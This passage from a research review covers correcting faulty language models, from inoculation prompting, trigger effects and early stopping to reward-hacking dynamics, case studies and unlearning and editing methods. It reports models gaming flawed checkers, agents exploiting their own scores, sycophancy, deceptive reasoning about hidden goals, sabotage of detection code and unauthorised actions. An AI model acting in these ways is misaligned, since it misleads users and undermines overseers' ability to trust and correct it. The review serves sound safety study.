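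When all 970 examples were bad, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were bad, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the rate remained at 4.5%. The researchers reported each run at the point where its rate under the inoculation prompt was highest, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it would at the end of training.

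Another experiment shows the effect more clearly. Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words, but training on a model's outputs can pass on its behaviour to a copy with the same starting weights, through what is called subliminal learning. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined data responded in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

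Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the bad data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so nothing in the data reveals which of them goes with speaking German. Training favours the task, because that requires a smaller change to the weights. Ordinary conversations don't involve number lists, so the lesson rarely shows. The good lists rule out the task as the explanation, which leaves the trigger. The share of the bad behaviour that appears in conversations containing the trigger is

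L = 1 / (1 + c/b + c/(a + q × g))

where b and g are the numbers of bad and good examples, and q measures how closely the good examples resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. For illustration, the researchers set a at 50 and c at 1,500. With 5,000 bad examples and no good ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching good examples raises it to 76%, but adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

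The experimental results are broadly consistent. In the test with inoculated answers, the misalignment rate was 15.7% with closely matching good examples, 9.7% when general instructions replaced them, and 6.0% when maths problems replaced them. The German effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from the prompts. A small image classifier behaved similarly. It trained on digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled digits of other kinds. When tested on patched digits that had never been mislabelled, it classified 9.8% as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

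Good data strengthens a trigger only when there are enough bad examples and some feature separates them from the good ones. The language-model experiments used only small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Clarke and colleagues also trained on good and bad examples together, so they did not test whether a later stage of good examples could strengthen a trigger too.

### Stopping before the misconduct spreads

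Developers could avoid the need for correction by ending fine-tuning before misconduct spreads. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that this is often possible and that emergent misalignment is less common than early reports suggested. They point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

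Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They then compared models trained on insecure code with otherwise identical models trained on secure code, the same kind of matched control that Tian and Rizoiu used. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of 12 open models did so in both of their training runs, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-V3.1. Three others did so in one run.

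The researchers also tested versions saved during training. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere, just as image classifiers usually learn clean patterns before they memorise wrong labels. In five of the seven affected runs, a saved version had learned at least 90% of the coding task without a significant rise in misalignment. In the other two, the last version without such a rise had learned 75% and 87% of the task. OpenAI does not give outsiders access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the task performance.

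However, the task in these experiments was writing insecure code, so stopping training early preserves the narrow wrong lesson and only keeps it from spreading to other behavior. It may not always prevent that spread. When given prompts designed to provoke misconduct, the version of Qwen3 that was stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one. But in DeepSeek-V3.1, such prompts had about the same effect on the early version as on a model trained on secure code.

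Early stopping also failed when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became misaligned, and no saved version reached 90% of task performance without misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between bad medical advice and test questions about harm and safety, which makes the narrow lesson hard to separate from the broader one. Askin and colleagues also used bad advice to produce misconduct in models of only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so smaller models' resistance seems to depend on the kind of bad example.

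## How do developers correct the effects of faulty rewards?

In the experiments on misconduct, models learned from bad answers that researchers had chosen. Reinforcement learning can go wrong without such answers, because the model writes its own attempts and can learn from bad ones if a flaw in the scoring rewards them.

### How a false success teaches

When developers train a model to write code, they often use an automatic checker that gives an attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt with the others:

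push on an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

A positive push makes that kind of attempt more likely, and a negative one less likely. The original formula, reproduced in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), also divides the result by the spread of the rewards. That rescales every push in the group by the same factor, so the simpler version is enough here.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. Two programs are correct, five fail, and one detects the checker's test cases and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. The checker passes three of the eight, so the average reward is 0.375.

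| Attempt | Push with this checker | Push with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct programs | +0.625 each | +0.75 each |
| One that only satisfies the checker | +0.625 | −0.25 |
| Five failures | −0.375 each | −0.25 each |

The false success gets the same push as the real ones. If the trick is easier than solving the problem, it will probably make up more of the successes in later groups. Getting the reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Once all eight attempts pass by using the trick, the average is 1 and every push is zero, so training on that task stops changing the model and the trick remains.

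Repairing the checker at that point may not help. If all eight attempts use the trick, a perfect checker scores each of them 0, so every push is still zero. If one attempt solves the problem without the trick, it gets a push of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. A repaired reward can therefore restore honest solutions only on tasks where the model still sometimes produces them.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

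Suppose instead that the checker makes random mistakes, rejecting 20% of correct programs and passing 20% of wrong ones. A correct program then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap between them is 0.6 instead of 1, so the average lesson points the same way but is weaker. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

where a false positive is a wrong attempt that passes and a false negative is a correct one that fails. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information, and below zero they favour wrong answers.

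Experiments broadly support this. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies, including one in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned mathematics with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. Its score rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. With half the questions reversed, it learned nothing. However, J does not fully predict the outcome. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, and false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. Slower learning also produces a worse final model if the training budget is fixed.

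Developers can compensate for random errors in rewards if they know how often the errors occur. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections that resemble the transition-matrix methods for wrong labels. One requires both the false-positive and false-negative rates, while the other requires only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, this second version raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when experimenters made the checker reject correct answers in certain formats. With real checkers' errors, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, the correction failed when the answer key contained mistakes that the model tended to make, even though the researchers supplied the true error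 rates.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A model can learn to cause a checker's systematic errors, but not its random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract long decimals. They used a perfect checker and added one flaw to it at a time. One version passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another passed any answer containing "python".

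Both models learned to produce the rewarded word. The "Certainly" model put it in front of mostly correct working, while the "python" model wrote something that looked like computer code and then made up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. Rewarding a phrase also rewards whatever the model usually does alongside it. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two models by how often each phrase appeared at the start of training and whether it tended to appear in better or worse answers.

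The checker's overall error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, accuracy stopped improving early. When it accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer, it passed fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

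False negatives were less harmful, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that the language-detection software misclassified. Both models then learned arithmetic.

Real checkers can make systematic errors without causing a collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks. One set was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 100 different tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about half of the programs they wrongly accepted contained real bugs. But on new tasks, the copies trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher.

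The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, and they did not become more common during the 400 training steps. When a subtle bug happens to pass one task's tests, the model probably learns nothing from the reward that works on other tasks, unlike when it finds a word that earns reward on every task. Zhang limits this conclusion to small models and short training runs.

### Correcting the reward during training

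Egashira and colleagues also tested whether a perfect checker could repair the damage when used for only some training steps. Using it once every ten steps mostly restored the models whose accuracy had stalled, but the model that wrote fake code needed it every second step to avoid collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. A perfect checker penalises wrong answers, so it does not discourage a habit that no longer causes them.

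Something similar may happen with more serious cheating. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied models that learned to exploit tests of computer code. Before the models cheated regularly, they became better at predicting which wrong programs the tests would accept. Switching to a correct reward suppressed the cheating, to 3% according to Zhang, but the models kept this ability. The ability doesn't show that a model is inclined to cheat, since a good programmer would have it too. But because it remains, a low rate of cheating under a correct reward is weak evidence about what the model would do under another flawed one.

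Developers can also subtract a penalty whenever they detect cheating, but this works only as well as the detection. In the experiments of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the detector recognised only some forms of cheating, and penalties led models to use the others. Penalties worked better in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where they kept a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's cheating below 20% while its genuine performance continued to improve. Filtering cheating out of the examples used for earlier fine-tuning worked about as well. These remedies relied on some access to the true reward or some knowledge of whether the model had cheated, which developers often lack.

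*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) shows that removing examples of cheating from supervised fine-tuning data is not always enough. Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. This raised its score on a 100-point cheating scale from 20.9 to 63.5. Leaving out a quarter of the bad demonstrations made no difference, presumably because the remaining ones taught the same lesson. Replacing that quarter with honest answers to the same tasks lowered the score by 21.0 points, though this narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

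Developers can also repair the reward and train a new model from scratch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this in simulations of pandemic control and blood-sugar monitoring, with programs much simpler than language models. The repaired rewards worked for newly trained programs. When training ran for much longer than it had during the repair, results improved in the pandemic simulation but got worse in the blood-sugar one. A repaired reward may still contain flaws that appear only with longer training.

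### Anthropic's study of cheating on production tasks

The experiments above mostly measured the cheating itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in prompts or by training it on documents that described them. They then gave it reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's training of Claude, choosing tasks on which a model could cheat. One way to cheat was to make a program exit with a success signal before the tests ran.

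At about the time the model learned to cheat, its other misconduct increased, although nobody had trained it to do anything else wrong. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful goals. When it worked on the code for the researchers' own project, which included tools for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. This is emergent misalignment again, but this time the narrow bad lesson came from a reward.

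The researchers next added ordinary safety training, which used reinforcement learning from human preferences on chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it used tools and acted over several steps. The correction had worked in the situations it covered, much as good conversations hid the effects of insecure code in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Safety training on a wider range of situations, including agentic ones, was effective, as was preventing the model from cheating.

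A third remedy, inoculation prompting, added one line to the prompt during reinforcement learning, telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of attempts, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. The added line limited what the model learned from cheating but did not fix the faulty reward. In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, but it preserved genuine performance less well than penalties or filtered data did. The previous section describes its other side effects.

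The study compared experimental models and did not repair a released one. The researchers also made cheating more likely by describing the tricks and choosing vulnerable tasks, so their results don't show how often this happens in normal training. Anthropic both trained the models and ran the main tests.

### Rolling back a flattering chatbot

OpenAI's best-known case of a faulty reward involved a model already in public use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

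OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail about the cause. OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

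An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.79 to 0.69. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

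OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, which is unsurprising because the new reward came from the same kind of judgement. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and released the update.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly. The next day it began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Returning to the old version undid the faulty training completely, but users also lost the update's intended improvements, including better use of memory and fresher information.

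OpenAI did not describe a correction stage for the faulty model. For later models, it said it would refine its training methods, give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, and add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said this kind of behaviour could now block a release. Both accounts come from OpenAI itself, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

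### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a less harmful case that was harder to undo. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. This was partly because the personality's instructions called for playful language. But the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was also biased. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems.

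OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company also found many such mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and suggests that a feedback loop made the habit worse. In such a loop, a model rewarded for mentioning goblins does so more often, developers train the next model on some of its answers, and that model learns the habit by imitation. Repairing the reward would not remove those answers from the training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which more serious behaviour passed between models in this way. Only 1.2% of the training examples contained reward hacking, but two of the six models trained on the data soon began to cheat during reinforcement learning.

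OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced how often GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins without any retraining. For future training, it removed the reward and filtered out data that mentioned the creatures. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

The instruction is a clear example of suppression, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the goblins back. All the counts are OpenAI's own, and its account gives no figures for a model trained after the reward was removed, so it is unconfirmed whether the more fundamental repair, training without that reward, worked.

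### Automated researchers and a true correction stage

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which tested separate correction stages on a larger scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop methods for correcting ten kinds of misconduct, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The models already had these problems, and the researchers did not trace them to particular rewards or documents.

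For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score based on three to five tests. The score combined how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed on each test. If the method failed to improve the model on any test, the total score was zero. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. Most methods used answers that the faulty model had written itself, so the model must often have been able to behave well already.

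The best methods improved behaviour on all ten problems, even when measured by a test the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, the corrected models did better than the originals in almost every case. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, which suggests that a correction stage needs varied measures of success.

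The researchers compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, while the people closed 20%. Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison was unequal because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The automated score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it.

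The corrections had side effects that the headline results do not show. The researchers rejected a method only if it clearly damaged general abilities, and their tests were too small to detect losses below about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method for correcting reward hacking lowered the score on school mathematics by 10 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a decline in instruction following for all ten problems is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

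The agents sometimes tried to exploit their own reward. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent tested the same model repeatedly to get a lucky score. None of the 39 methods became a reported result.

In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the fully trained release. This time the agents had optimised directly for the simulated conversations, so the result is weaker evidence that the improvement would extend to other situations.

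Anthropic's own researchers checked all of this, using another Claude model to conduct and judge the conversations. They did not test whether the corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This omission matters to anyone who plans to put a correction stage before the end of training, because later rewards could teach the same misconduct again.

### Withholding a model

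A developer can also decide not to release a model whose problems it hasn't fixed. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the reports do not name.

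No public account attributes these problems to a particular faulty reward, but one report suggests a conflict between training goals. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A reward for finishing tasks could plausibly encourage both persistence and unauthorised actions, since a model that stops to ask permission may leave the task unfinished.

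Withholding the model protects users from its behaviour but does not change its weights. OpenAI has not said whether it will retrain the model or add a correction stage. It based its decision to withhold the model on internal tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published tests of unauthorised behaviour, but it tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

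## How do unlearning and editing algorithms work?

Developers can change a faulty model's weights with unlearning and editing algorithms, which usually need far less computation than a new training run. Unlearning requires a forget set (the data whose influence developers want to remove) and usually a retain set (data on which the model should keep performing well). Editing requires someone to know which fact the model has wrong and what the correct one is.

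### Retraining only part of a model

Training again without the bad data is the surest form of unlearning, and Bourtoule and colleagues make it cheaper through preparation. Their method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Add the slices to training one at a time, saving a copy of the weights before each addition.
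3. To answer a question, let all the models vote.
4. To unlearn an example, return to the copy saved before its slice was added, delete the example, and retrain that one model from there.

The result is exact because no remaining weight has ever depended on the deleted example. With 20 shards and 50 slices, a single deletion can take as little as 1/510 of the work of full retraining. But the saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. Eight examples scattered at random fall in almost seven of the 20 shards on average, and 39 examples fall in about 17. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a 4.63-fold speed-up for eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, but only a 1.36-fold speed-up for 39 deletions from ImageNet.

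SISA can also lower accuracy, since each model learns from a small part of the data. The drop was under two percentage points on simple tasks. On ImageNet, the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting every model from weights pretrained on other data reduced the drop to about two points, but SISA cannot remove anything the models learned in that pretraining.

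A popular falsehood on the web would probably appear in every shard, so removing it would mean retraining every model. Developers who distrust certain sources could put them in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues show that a similar arrangement saves time when some users are more likely than others to request deletion. But developers must choose this grouping before training, and SISA requires them to run many models for every answer. Most unlearning methods for language models start from a single finished model and only approximate the effect of retraining.

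### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

The simplest approximation is to run training backwards. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient of the loss, and gradient ascent adds it:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient of the loss on the forget set

This cannot exactly undo the original steps, and it has no natural end. In the toy model of the French capital, z is the log odds of Berlin over Paris and p is the probability of Berlin. Each ascent step on the false statement has this effect:

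new z = old z − η × (1 − p)

While the model gives Berlin a high probability, 1 − p is close to zero and the steps are tiny. As Berlin becomes less likely, the steps grow towards their full size, η, and stay there. Starting from z = 4 with a learning rate of 0.5, gradient ascent takes about 117 steps to make the two cities equally likely and only about a dozen more to reduce Berlin to 1%. After another 100 steps, the odds against Berlin exceed 10²³ to one. Gradient ascent continues to lower Berlin's probability even after it falls below the small value that a reference model would give it.

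In a real network, these steps also change weights that other knowledge depends on. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model loses its general abilities and soon writes gibberish. They studied it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to forget two authors, it came closest to the reference model at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. Stopping early could help, but the best time to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern.

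Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set:

loss = loss on the retain set − loss on the forget set

The added term, the retain loss, penalizes damage to knowledge that the model should keep. It cannot fall below zero, but the forget loss can grow without limit, so training can keep lowering the total loss by making the forget set ever less likely.

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, tested gradient ascent and gradient difference on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark. General usefulness was 0.599 for the reference model, 0.008 after gradient ascent and 0.453 after gradient difference. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model had to forget the Harry Potter books. After gradient difference, it scored 0.004 on related knowledge it should have kept, compared with 0.687 for the reference model.

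### Slowing the ascent

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It adapts preference optimisation by treating each answer in the forget set as the worse of a pair, with no better one beside it. If p is the answer's current probability and r its original probability, the loss is

(2/b) × log(1 + (p/r)^b)

where b is a setting that the developer chooses. The gradient of this loss is the gradient used in ascent, multiplied by

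2p^b / (p^b + r^b)

At the start p equals r, so this weight is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With b = 1, the weight falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. In the toy model, once the probability of Berlin has fallen to 1%, another 100 NPO steps lower it only to about 0.5%. NPO still has no stopping point, but Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple classifier's parameters drift with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, and at a constant rate under gradient ascent.

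NPO uses the original model's probabilities, so developers must keep a copy of that model or record its answers. Otherwise, the method takes little compute. Unlearning ten authors from the TOFU benchmark took about 60 training steps on two graphics processors.

Zhang and colleagues also combined NPO with a retain term. When the model had to forget 20 authors, this was the only method they tested that passed a statistical comparison with the reference model while largely preserving other abilities. Passing means the test found no clear difference on up to 300 questions, which does not prove there was none. Increasing the weight of the retain term improved both forgetting and general ability up to a point, perhaps because the term preserved the form of the answers while NPO removed the facts. Beyond that point, more weight made forgetting worse again.

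The balance was worse in a smaller model. In tests by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, using NPO to make the model forget 20 authors left it with a usefulness score of 0.393, a third below the reference model's 0.591.

### Pushing internal activity towards a random direction

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal activity instead of targeting its answers directly. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU works on one chosen layer of the network. Before training, it draws a random direction u, which then stays fixed. It minimises

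|h(forget) − c × u|² + α × |h(retain) − h₀(retain)|²

where h is the layer's current activity, h₀ is its activity in the original model, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect the retain set. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

RMU's forget term is lowest when the activity matches the target, so RMU has an end point, unlike gradient ascent. If the activity matched the target exactly for every forget text, later layers would receive the same signal for all of them. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) illustrate this in *Forget What Comes Next* with an invented author whose father is a florist and whose mother is a game developer. Once RMU has made the activity identical for questions about the two parents, the model has to answer them the same way.

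RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an openly published model, on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's average score on the general exam MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its scores dropped steeply in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what the researchers wanted to remove. They used Wikipedia text as the retain set, which did little to separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary knowledge.

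RMU also needs some tuning because its results depend on both the layer and c. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that c should exceed the size of the original activity. The paper's adaptive version of RMU sets c in proportion to that size for each text, which reduces the tuning but doesn't eliminate it.

### Shrinking the weights that matter most

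Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, avoid further training altogether. Their method looks for weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, and moves those weights towards zero. It measures a weight's importance, F, by the average squared gradient of the model's log probability with respect to that weight. The rule is:

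if F(forget) > α × F(all), new weight = old weight × min(λ × F(all) / F(forget), 1)

All other weights stay as they are. Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1. A weight that is five times as important to the forget set as to the whole dataset does not change. One that is 20 times as important shrinks to 5% of its value, and one that is 100 times as important shrinks to 1%. The threshold matters because most weights have some importance to the forget set, and shrinking all of them would ruin the model.

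Developers need the full training data only once, to calculate F(all). They can then discard the data and keep only F(all), which is one number per weight. On image classifiers, Foster and colleagues got results comparable to those of methods that include retraining.

Dampening has worked less well on language models. In the WMDP experiments, it lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score only to 50.2%, while the model's MMLU score fell to 40.7%. Facts in a language model may share too many weights for dampening to isolate a few facts. However, the researchers who ran these experiments were comparing dampening with their own method, RMU.

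### Which unlearning methods lead in 2026

BLADE, the method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, gives forgetting a definite end. It trains the model to spread its probability over many possible next tokens, and measures the spread by the entropy, H:

forget loss = max(0, τ × log V − H)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and τ is a fraction that sets the target. Once the spread at a position in the text reaches the target, the loss and its gradient there are exactly zero. Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes a few steps on the retain set to repair damage. If performance on that set still drops below a limit, the weight on protecting it rises quickly and falls slowly.

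BLADE trains a set of added weights, equal to about 0.2% of a 7-billion-parameter model, so developers can restore the original model by switching them off. It used between a fifth and a half of the memory of rival methods but generally took 1.5 to 2 times as long.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared BLADE with other methods on TOFU and MUSE. The latter, as *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes it, requires a model to forget long real texts, either the Harry Potter books or BBC news articles. Its tests cover both repeating passages and answering questions about them. The scores below combine forgetting with retained performance, and are close to zero when either fails:

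| Method | TOFU, ten authors | MUSE books | MUSE news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.676 | 0.739 | 0.660 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Gradient difference | 0.614 | 0.011 | 0.479 |
| NPO | 0.603 | 0.638 | 0.522 |
| SimNPO | 0.248 | 0.753 | 0.440 |
| RMU | 0.583 | 0.738 | 0.531 |
| PDU | 0.740 | 0.600 | 0.577 |
| BLADE | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.544 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not need the original model. PDU also adjusts how strongly it protects retained data during training, but it relaxes that protection as readily as it tightens it. PDU did best on the news articles, but its score fell to 0.005 when the forget set was four times larger and to 0.02 after two successive rounds of unlearning. BLADE stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 in the same kinds of test.

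Some methods score higher than the reference model on TOFU and the MUSE books, even though the reference model is the standard for successful removal. They do so because the score keeps rising as the forgotten answers become less likely. BLADE gave the forgotten TOFU answers an average probability of 1.5%, compared with 12.7% for a model that had never seen the ten authors. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model behaves as if it had never learned the data.

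Several other recent papers also claim leading results. Shkabrii and colleagues report the best average trade-off across eight tests, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their method, PINT, trains the model so that its internal activity before each forgotten token is statistically independent of which token comes next. Unlike RMU, PINT can leave that activity varied, so the invented author's parents could still have different occupations, such as actor and literature professor. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) claims the best overall score on TOFU and the best balance on WMDP. *EvoMU* (2026) claims the best retained performance among the methods it compares on one version of TOFU.

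Each of these methods' developers ran their own comparisons, using different rival methods and metrics. Shkabrii and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on each method's settings. They also warn that most studies compare only one saved version of each model, so the ranking changes with how researchers choose that version. Shkabrii and colleagues instead compare methods over a range of forgetting strengths.

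The ranking of methods can also change with the task. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small models to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A simple method that made the model's answers as uncertain as possible left 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU did worse on both, with 6.8% and 62%. Across these studies, plain gradient ascent reliably does badly, but no method clearly leads on every benchmark.

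### What takes the place of the old answer

Most of these methods specify what a model should stop saying but not what it should say instead. After gradient ascent, the model often produces repeated words or gibberish. Raising the entropy leaves it uncertain, and RMU leaves its internal activity largely unrelated to the question. After dampening, the model gives whatever answer the weakened weights produce.

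Developers can also train a model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to refuse common-sense questions too. NPO with a retain term gave fluent answers in the right form but with wrong details. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* shows two similar examples, in which the model replaces the correct name with another one.

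A wrong name is acceptable when the goal is to protect someone's privacy, but a model that replaces Berlin with Madrid still misinforms its users. With SISA, the new answer depends on the remaining data, so it would be Paris if enough of that data supports it. With the other methods, the right answer has to come from the model's existing knowledge or from the retain set.

### Rewriting one fact

Editing supplies the new answer directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced rank-one model editing, or ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each layer of a language model includes a block that processes the activity at each token separately, and ROME treats one matrix in that block, W, as a store of facts. A pattern of activity that represents the subject, such as France, enters as a key, k. The matrix turns it into a value, v = Wk, which carries information about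 the subject to later layers. Changing the French capital from Berlin to Paris takes three steps:

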